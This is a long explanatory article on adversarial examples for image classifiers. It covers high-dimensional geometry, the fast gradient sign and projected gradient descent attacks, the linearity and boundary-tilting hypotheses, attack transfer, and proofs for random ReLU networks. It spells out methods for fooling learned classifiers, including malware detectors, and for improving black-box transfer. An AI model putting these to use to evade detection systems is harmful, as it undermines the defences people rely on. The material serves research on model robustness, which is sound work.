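# High-dimensional geometry and whether adversarial inputs are inevitable

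## Adversarial inputs and distances in high dimensions

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then shifted the colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the classifier labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

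Some explanations attribute adversarial inputs to the number of dimensions. An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Even a small colour image has thousands of dimensions. Distances and angles in such a space behave differently than in three dimensions, and some researchers argue that this alone puts an error close to almost every input, whatever the model. If they are right, no training method can remove adversarial inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, still regard it as an open question whether the weakness comes mainly from geometry and data or from the design of neural networks.

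### The discovery papers

Attempts to fool learned filters predate the panda example. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and after them Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by editing the emails. These researchers were not yet trying to keep the edits as small as possible.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the shortest change that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the change's length and the network's loss on the wrong label, and adjusted the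 weighting until the network output that label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a photograph classifier, label pictures of quite different things "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel cut one small network's accuracy on its training images from 100% to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Inputs built against one MNIST model also fooled the others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on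 the pair.

A second group, working in computer security, independently reached much the same method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) found it easy to get a malicious PDF file past a learned malware detector. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared at a conference in 2013.

### Classifiers and gradient attacks

The set-up of Biggio and colleagues already has most of the parts that later work uses. A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Theirs computes a continuous score g(x), then labels the input legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label switches, here at g(x) = 0. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and tries to push the score as far below zero as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the starting point.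 This maximum is the perturbation budget, usually written ε. In spam filtering, it might be the number of words a spammer can change before the message no longer serves its purpose.

A gradient attack searches for an adversarial input by following the gradient of the model's loss (or score) with respect to the input, with the weights fixed. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Its gradient with respect to x gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate of the input increases.

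The cheapest version takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which produced the gibbon, sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

so that each coordinate moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. For a two-class linear model, no other change within the budget does more damage, and Goodfellow and colleagues built a linear explanation of the whole phenomenon on that observation. For a neural network the step is only an approximation, because the gradient changes along the way.

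Iterated attacks take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues extended the one-step method in this way, clipping the pixel values at every iteration to keep the total change within the budget; the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017) lists their version as the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent, now the standard test of a defence, repeats the update

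xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the permitted region back into it. The search usually begins at a random point near the original image. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), it is much more effective than the single step, especially against models whose training aimed at robustness.

An attacker who cannot see the model's weights cannot compute its gradient directly. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by collecting data from the same source as the model's training data, training a substitute classifier on it and attacking the substitute.

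### What counts as an adversarial input

"Gibbon" is clearly an error. In less clear cases, definitions differ on when a changed input counts as adversarial, and a theorem that holds under one definition can fail under another. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare the model's new output with. Here x is the original input, x′ is a changed input within the budget, h is the model and c is the true labelling.

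- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The model gives the two inputs different labels. The true labels play no part.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The model is wrong about the changed input, which therefore belongs to the error set, the set of all inputs that the model misclassifies.
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The model fails to give the changed input the true label of the original.

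The definitions are equivalent if the model labels x correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and changes that nobody can see, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

The definitions can give different results for a perfect classifier. Its error set is empty, so it has no adversarial inputs at any budget under the error-region definition. But if an input lies close to the true border between two classes, a small change can move it across the border and correctly change the prediction. Under the other two definitions, this is a successful attack.

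Diochnos and colleagues also describe an imperfect model that looks safe if an attack has to change its prediction but fragile if an attack has to make it wrong. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is 1 when certain bits all equal 1. The model has learned the same kind of rule with superfluous bits added. To illustrate their formulas, suppose the true rule uses two bits and the learned rule uses those two and 18 more. The model then outputs 0 for nearly every string. To change that prediction, an attacker must set all 20 bits to 1, which takes ten flips on average. Making the model wrong takes only one flip on average, because the attacker just has to set the two bits in the true rule to 1. The true label is then 1 while the model still outputs 0.

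Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default for this reason. A theorem that uses this definition has to assume that the model makes some errors to begin with, which matters for any claim that adversarial inputs are inevitable.

### Measuring the size of a change

A budget also needs a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither matches human perception exactly, and lecture notes from MIT recommend choosing the permitted changes to suit the problem. They list one alternative, permitting any image that triggers activity similar to the original's in a hidden layer of a reference network.

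A change that is small in the ℓ∞ norm can be large in the ℓ2 norm. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. If each runs from 0 to 1, every such image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional unit cube. A common budget lets the attacker change each coordinate by up to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour value and about 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who changes every coordinate by the full amount makes a change of ℓ2 length (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is longer than the cube's edge.

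It is still short by the standards of the cube as a whole. For two random points of the cube, the squared difference in any one coordinate averages 1/6, so the squared distance averages 3,072/6 = 512 and the points typically lie about 22.6 apart. The attacker's change covers less than 8% of that. (A random point of the cube looks like television static, so 22.6 is a fact about the cube and tells us little about the distance between two photographs.)

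Both lengths grow with the square root of the number of coordinates, so the 8% stays the same at any resolution as long as the attacker may change each coordinate by 8/255. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the average change per coordinate shrinks as resolution increases. A length of 1.74 spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 × 224 colour image changes each one by only about 0.0045, little more than one 8-bit step. To compare image sizes fairly, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide the squared ℓ2 length by the number of coordinates, which gives the mean squared error.

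### Random directions and equators

Two facts about high-dimensional spheres carry much of the theory, and a single short calculation yields both.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. If the chosen direction is the first axis and the random one is an arrow of length 1 with n coordinates, the cosine of the angle between them is the arrow's first coordinate. The squares of the arrow's coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n and the first coordinate has a typical size of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and angles of all sizes are common. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, and the two directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle.

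Random noise is weak largely because of this near-orthogonality. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, such as the loss gradient at a given image. A random change of length 1.74 typically moves the image only 0.031 along or against the gradient, about 1/55 as far as a change of the same length that points straight along it. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack".

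For the second fact, we can treat the chosen direction as the north pole of a sphere of radius 1. The equator is the set of points at right angles to it, and the first coordinate of any point is its height above the equator. In 3,072 dimensions these heights have a standard deviation of 0.018 and follow a nearly normal distribution, so about 95% of the sphere's area lies within 0.036 of the equator. On an ordinary globe, a band of that width would hold 3.6% of the area. The share of area above height t is at most e^(−nt²/2), which for t = 0.1 is less than one part in four million. Since the pole was chosen arbitrarily, the same holds for any equator. Solid balls have a related property, described in course slides from UMass, that all but a fraction e^(−εd) of the volume of a d-dimensional unit ball lies within ε of its surface.

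Suppose a model misclassified exactly the southern hemisphere. About 95% of the points it classified correctly would lie within roughly 0.036 of an error. The concentration theorems extend this reasoning from hemispheres to error sets of any shape.

### Existence and reach

The hemisphere argument shows that an error is close by but gives no way of finding one. Whether a bad point lies within the budget is a separate question from whether the search actually used would find it. Diochnos and colleagues state explicitly that their definitions only assert that a nearby point exists, and that finding it may be computationally infeasible.

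In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a network that withstood random noise failed completely under a smaller, optimized change. Gradient searches can also miss adversarial inputs. Biggio and colleagues warned that descent may stall in a flat region far from any real data, where the classifier's score is unreliable and the sample may or may not evade detection. They added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate samples, but this made the changes larger.

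In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defence presented at a leading security conference. It had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, but when Carlini ran its creators' own attack on a subset of the test images, accuracy rose to 100%. He changed one character to reverse the sign of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%. The original attack had missed adversarial images that were within the allowed perturbation size.

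Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a budget, is provisional because a better attack can lower it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each example they examined, to find out how much a gradient search might miss. They took the results to suggest that a model that withstands this attack will withstand any other that relies on gradients alone. The results are evidence only about what gradient searches can find, so worse points that no gradient leads to could still exist.

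Attacking a model uses the same procedure as training it, but on different variables. As Carlini puts it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through a network's layers, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the input, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples*. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

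Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent functions that resist adversarial inputs, but that the theorem behind this fact does not establish whether training will find one. Ordinary training also sets no limit on how far the weights can move, whereas an attacker must stay within ε of the original image.

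## The linearity hypothesis and its tests

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks have adversarial inputs because the networks are so nonlinear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are instead too linear, and that a linear function of thousands of inputs adds up thousands of tiny changes into one large change in the output.

### The derivation

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. If an attacker adds η to the input x, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no coordinate of η may exceed ε in size. The attacker therefore raises the score most by moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that η = ε · sign(w). Each coordinate then adds ε|wᵢ|, for a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With n coordinates and weights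 of average size m, the total is εmn.

Random signs shift the output much less than the attacker's signs do, because most of the contributions cancel. The random shift averages zero and has a typical size of ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When all n weights have equal size, the attacker's shift is √n times the typical random shift, which is about 55 times for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image and 388 times for the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 one. A random direction's component along the gradient is typically smaller than its full length by the same factor. Equal weights give the largest ratio. Weights drawn from a bell curve give about 80% of √n, and a classifier that uses a single input gives a ratio of 1.

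Suppose the weights all have size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. With 3,072 inputs, the attack shifts the score by 0.96, while random signs typically shift it by 0.017. With 150,528 inputs, the shifts are 47 and 0.12.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier's output should not depend on changes too small for an 8-bit image to record, but a linear classifier responds to such changes if they all line up with its weights. They compare this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to whatever part of the input matches its weights, even when the rest of the picture is far stronger.

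### From linear models to networks

Designers keep deep networks close to linear because linear parts are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units are curved, but designers tune networks that use them so that the units stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that an attack derived for linear models should also work on deep networks, and tested this with the fast gradient sign method.

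The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier in the table is a linear model that converts its scores into probabilities.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
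| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The perturbations are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and the change is plainly visible, although the digits stay legible because nearly all their pixels are either black or white. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a perturbation of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

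A radial-basis network responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre point. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence, compared with 60.6% confidence on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune in this limited sense. However, their units tolerate little variation in their inputs and generalize poorly. The group also trained deeper networks with enough of this nonlinearity to resist attack, but these had high error even on the training set.

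A later experiment also linked linearity more to confidence than to the errors themselves. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained small ReLU networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. As the attack grew stronger, the networks' accuracy curves kept crossing, so no level of decay was consistently safer, but their confidence curves stayed clearly apart. However, weight decay is a rough proxy for linearity. It shrinks a network's slopes without necessarily making the network less linear, and smaller slopes would lower confidence anyway.

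Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the change matters as much as the derivation implies. A maxout network trained on images with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack. Training the same kind of network on fast-gradient-sign images reduced its error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. They then moved one test digit along the attack direction and plotted the ten class scores. The scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong label held over a wide range of step sizes. For that digit, at least, the errors filled a broad region, which does not fit the view that adversarial inputs lie in rare pockets.

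### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why adversarial inputs made for one model often fool others. They argued that extreme nonlinearity and overfitting cannot readily explain this, since highly nonlinear models with excess capacity would not be expected to label unfamiliar inputs in the same way. In the linear account, a change can cause an error if it points partly along a model's gradient and is large enough. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so their gradients point in similar directions.

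In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that neural networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. To test this, they built adversarial digits against a maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to two simpler models. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the radial-basis network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of that gap came from the two models' different error rates. When they counted only digits that both models in a pair got wrong, softmax matched the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the radial-basis network matched it 54.3% of the time.

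Linear behaviour therefore seems to account for a good part of transfer, though not all of it, as the group acknowledged. Even a radial-basis network agrees with another model more than half the time on which of nine wrong labels to assign. This agreement suggests that the network has a strong linear component of its own.

### Does the class signal grow as fast as the attack?

The derivation compares the attack with random noise, but to fool a classifier, the attack must also outweigh the evidence for the correct class, which can grow with the number of inputs too. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this their main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The attack changes a linear classifier's decision once ε exceeds |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, where b is a constant added to the score. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n grows,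 the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the required ε stays the same.

One test of the linearity hypothesis compared two support vector machines trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. One was trained on the original 28 × 28 images and the other on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified took a change of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases if the change is spread evenly.

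Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial inputs. Their images had 100 × 100 pixels, with random static in the left half and a right half that was solid black in one class and solid white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half roughly equal weights. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the black or white half mid-grey, which produces an image that people would also place between the two classes. The model is linear and its input has 10,000 dimensions, so linearity and high dimension together are not sufficient for adversarial inputs.

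The objection limits the linear argument but does not refute it, as a simple case shows. Suppose that each of n coordinates averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and that the classifier adds them all up. The sum averages +nμ or −nμ, with noise of standard deviation √n·σ, so the classifier is about 99.9% accurate once √n·μ reaches 3σ. Shifting every coordinate by μ toward the other class brings an average input to the decision boundary, and shifting them by 2μ makes the classifier get nearly every input wrong.

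With 3,072 coordinates, the classifier reaches 99.9% accuracy when μ is 0.054σ, and with 150,528 it needs only 0.008σ. High dimension therefore allows a classifier to be accurate even when the evidence in each coordinate is so weak that a tiny change reverses its decision, but it does not make every problem like this. If μ is large, as in the black-and-white images, the attacker must make a large change however many coordinates there are. The √n gap between the attack and random noise holds in both cases because it does not depend on μ.

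### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's results on MNIST digits raise a further difficulty for the linear account. A change that fools a linear classifier trained to separate 3s from 7s is easy to see and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas one that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like static. If linearity alone caused both, one would expect them to look more alike.

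One explanation for adversarial inputs is that real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate two classes well within that part and still run close alongside it, so a short step off it in the right direction crosses the boundary. A random step is unlikely to go in that direction, which explains why random noise does little harm.

Tanay and Griffin measured how far a linear classifier's boundary tilts relative to that of a baseline classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. The baseline's boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two averages. The deviation angle is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. If the boundary of the classifier under study passes near the midpoint of the two averages, its distance from each average is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle, so the distance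 falls towards zero as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

Tilting the boundary toward a direction in which the data hardly vary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in the original direction and one millionth in the direction of tilt. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but shrinks the distance from a class average to the boundary by a factor of more than six.

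Overfitting can tilt the boundary in this way. They replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure static, which no rule can classify reliably. With ordinary regularization (a penalty that discourages fitting every last training image), the classifier stayed within 3 degrees of the baseline. Without regularization, it fitted all the training images, including the static, and its deviation angle rose to 87 degrees. Barely visible changes that looked like noise then fooled it. This is evidence for part of the original hypothesis, since the classifier was still linear and it failed in the way GoogLeNet does.

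On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularization raised the deviation angle from about 4 to 83 degrees, and test error was lowest at a middle setting. The regularization protected the classifier only when the classifier worked on raw pixels. After a common preprocessing step that rescales every direction of the data to equal variance, the best-performing classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it, and any random change could fool it too.

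Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same tilting. They did not test this on deep networks, and said they did not know how to regularize such networks effectively. If overfitting is the cause, separately trained networks would also have to tilt in similar directions, because adversarial examples transfer between them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* offers a related conjecture.

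The 2019 paper proposes that training on adversarial inputs removes the tilt of the decision boundary. The loss gradient, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary, would then lie along the thin region that real images occupy, and changing an image along the gradient would look meaningful to a person.

### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is made of flat pieces. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes one fixed linear function of its input, and each switch begins a new piece. (Linearity here concerns the input, with the weights fixed. Approximating a network as linear in its weights is a separate matter.)

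*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for locating every switch along a straight line between two inputs. The algorithm follows the line through the first layer and marks each point where the input to some unit crosses zero. It then does the same for the next layer on each segment between marks. Because it deals with a line instead of a whole region, it gives exact answers for fairly large networks, often in seconds.

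They applied it to the line from an image to a fast-gradient-sign version that the network labelled differently. If the network were exactly linear over the whole step, the line would lie within a single piece, but it crossed many. It also tended to cross more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two image sets, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

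Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the hypothesis does not require exact linearity. A line could cross many pieces with nearly equal slopes, and the starting gradient would still describe the whole step well. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each later piece, and found an average difference above 250%. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

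Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack were more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. This seems to conflict with the claim that networks fail because they are too linear. But it makes sense if steep slopes cause the failures, since a network can be almost perfectly linear around an image and still hardly respond to small changes. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or the other way round.

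### Removing nonlinearity from the attacker's model

Guo, Li and Chen (2020) tested the hypothesis by studying how attacks transfer between networks in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. If networks share a roughly linear core, an attack computed on a more linear model should transfer better to others. They took VGG-19, an image network with 93.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, removed the ReLUs from its last two blocks, and briefly retrained it because the removal had reduced its accuracy. They then used it to build adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and tried them on networks of other designs.

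Against one target, a wide residual network, iterated attacks built on the original VGG-19 succeeded 64.3% of the time. Removing the ReLUs raised this to 76.7%, and adding the best amount of retraining raised it to 91.4%. More linearity did not always help, because removing too many ReLUs made the model so inaccurate that its gradients no longer resembled those of its targets. Single-step attacks from the model that had not been retrained also did worse than before. Guo and colleagues regard the hypothesis as "partially verified".

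Their final method changes only the gradient calculation. The network processes the image as usual, but backpropagation through the later layers proceeds as if the ReLUs were not there, so units that are off no longer block the gradient. This raised the average success rate of iterated attacks from 51.5% to 78.4% across five CIFAR-10 target networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average rose from 22.2% to 46.2% at the same budget.

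### How both results can be true

Sotoudeh and Thakur examined how one network's output bends along an attack line, while Guo and colleagues examined which direction is best to move in. An output can rise steeply overall while bending many times on the way.

The two findings may have a common cause. A direction that changes the output a lot probably also changes the inputs to many hidden units a lot, so more of those inputs cross zero. If so, an effective attack direction should cross more of the network's linear pieces than a random direction does. The bends between pieces are probably in different places in different networks, so a gradient that ignores some of them would keep more of what the networks have in common.

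The attacks of Guo and colleagues on VGG-19 itself also suggest that the network is not linear over the whole step. A single step along the sign of the true gradient fooled it on 66.7% of images, while the iterated attack, which recomputes the gradient, fooled it on 99.96%. Recomputing would help the attacker little if the network were linear over that distance. A single step with the altered gradient, which is technically wrong, fooled it on 92.5%. One plausible reason is that the true gradient leaves out units that are off at the original image but switch on during the step.

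### The version that survives

The change in loss caused by a step η is

J(x + η) − J(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇J(x + tη) · η dt,

which is the average, over the path, of the gradient's dot product with the step. Exact linearity would keep the gradient constant, so that the total equalled its value at the start, ε‖∇J‖₁. The measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur rule that out for the networks they studied. But an attack needs only a large average, and the gradient can change a great deal along the way while still pointing broadly in the direction of the step. A single step that works on two images in three is good evidence that it often does.

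The hypothesis thus holds in a limited form, in which the gradient is steep and stays useful for a short distance. That distance matters for theory as well as for attacks. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) studied a game in which an attacker and a defender each add a change of ℓ2 length up to ε to an input. They proved that if the boundary is effectively flat within 2ε of every input, the single gradient step is the attacker's best reply to any defence in the game. They defend this assumption by arguing that the creases where flat parts of a boundary meet have zero volume. But the regions within 2ε of those creases have volume, so the assumption becomes harder to satisfy as ε grows.

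The √n factor explains why a perturbation along a steep gradient does far more damage than random noise of the same size, but not why trained networks have gradients steep enough to overturn their correct answers. Boundary tilting is one candidate explanation. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still list it alongside local linearity as one of several competing explanations. Their own explanation, which they tested on 18 networks, concerns the dimension of the regions that a network confidently assigns to each class. For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved that the gradient is steep enough, and stays useful over a long enough step, to change the network's answer.

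## Proofs that neural networks have adversarial inputs

A network with random weights is untrained and has no meaningful accuracy for an attack to reduce. Theorems about such networks therefore use the changed-prediction definition, under which an attack succeeds if it flips the sign of the output. They show that, for a fixed input, a small change flips the sign for most random draws of the weights. The inputs can come from any distribution and need not fill the space.

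Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first such theorem for ℓ2 distance that covers a large class of networks. The theorem applies even to tasks for which some other classifier would resist attack. They consider these tasks the most interesting because people solve them without being fooled.

### A random two-layer network

The simplest case has one hidden layer of k units. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, write it as

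f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x),

where the sum runs over the hidden units, ψ is an activation function such as the ReLU, and each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 at random. The entries of each weight vector w_ℓ come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, so each weight vector has a length of about 1. The input x has length √d, as it would if its coordinates had a typical size of 1.

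With these scales, each w_ℓ · x is a normal variable with variance 1. The output is a sum of k terms of constant size with random signs, divided by √k, so it has constant size too, whatever d and k are. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓ · x),

and by the same reasoning its length is also constant. For the ReLU, both the output and the gradient's length are typically about 0.7.

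If the function were exactly linear, the shortest change that brings the output to zero would have length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. For a wide ReLU network, this ratio is below 2 in about 95% of draws of the random weights. An input with 3,072 coordinates has length about 55, so a change of length 2 is less than 4% of the input's length. With 150,528 coordinates, the same change is about 0.5%.

The ratio is small because the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the input. In this ReLU network, the output equals the dot product of the gradient and the input. For vectors of these lengths in 3,072 dimensions, that product could be as large as 39, but it is typically about 0.7.

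### Why the function stays nearly linear

The gradient must not change much during the step. For a smooth activation, the matrix of second derivatives measures how fast it changes:

∇²f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ w_ℓᵀ ψ″(w_ℓ · x).

Along a direction u chosen in advance, each unit adds a term to the curvature proportional to (w_ℓ · u)². Since w_ℓ is nearly perpendicular to u, this square is about 1/d. The terms have random signs and their sum is divided by √k, so the total curvature along u is also about 1/d.

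An attacker's direction depends on the weights, so the proof has to cover every direction at once. Bubeck and colleagues check a fine grid of directions, and the number of directions in it grows exponentially with d. The worst curvature on the grid is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, rather than 1/d. Over a step of constant length, the gradient therefore changes by about 1/√d, which is small compared with the gradient's length, which is also constant. The function is nearly linear over any distance well below √d.

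*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a compact version of the last step. Suppose the output is positive and at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of the input. If the attacker moves the input 2a/C downhill, the slope along the path is always at least 2C/3. The output therefore falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips.

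A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the proof for ReLU networks relies on counting the units that switch on or off. A unit switches only if the change to its input is larger than its original input. For a step of length 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x, a unit switches with probability about 1/(π√d), or one unit in 170 when d is 3,072. A network with 100,000 hidden units would cross nearly 600 boundaries between linear pieces during this step and still have almost the same gradient afterward.

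The theorem for smooth activations allows any large width k that is less than exponential in the input dimension d. The ReLU version needs somewhat more than d units and has a tighter upper limit on width. In experiments on random networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the output in all 10,000 samples once d and k were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k.

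In the ReLU case, Bubeck and colleagues could also replace the gradient with Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, a direction that does not depend on the input. A step forwards or backwards along it works for most inputs. About half the units are active at any given input, so this direction is roughly 45 degrees from the gradient and the step must be about 1.4 times as long.

### Deeper networks

Daniely and Shacham's theorem covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. When a ReLU is off, it removes one column from the next layer's weight matrix. They show that a random matrix with many more columns than rows still passes on changes in every output direction after losing a large share of its columns. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a constant throughout a neighbourhood of the input. An attacker who follows the gradient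 in small steps therefore eventually pushes the output past zero, even if the network is not nearly linear.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers get narrower with depth. Its theorem assumes only that the narrowest layer's width exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. A single gradient step is enough to produce an adversarial input, and the step's length relative to the input's is at most a constant divided by √d, where d is the input dimension. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens quickly as networks get deeper.

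A proof that random ReLU networks have adversarial inputs must limit their depth, because each wide layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after the first layer and about 60 after the second. Bartlett and colleagues prove that with at least d³ layers of suitable width, where d is the input dimension, the output is almost constant over the sphere of inputs, so changing the input doesn't flip its sign. For d = 3,072, d³ is about 29 billion layers, and a network that gives every input the same label would be useless as a classifier.

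Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, note that a very deep random network that uses both labels must still have adversarial inputs, for the isoperimetric reasons that apply to any classifier on a sphere. But the network's output becomes rougher as depth increases, so a single gradient step would probably have more trouble finding these inputs.

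The main theorem of Montanari and Wu removes the upper limit on width. Earlier results had left open whether exponentially wide networks were safer, and the theorem shows that they are not. The activation can be almost any continuous function whose slope does not grow too fast. The proof needs to show near-linearity only along the gradient, instead of in every direction as earlier proofs did. In the two-layer case, the gradient at x depends on the first-layer weights partly through their products with x. Once those products are known, the rest of the weights is still random and independent of them, so one can directly calculate the output after a step along the gradient.

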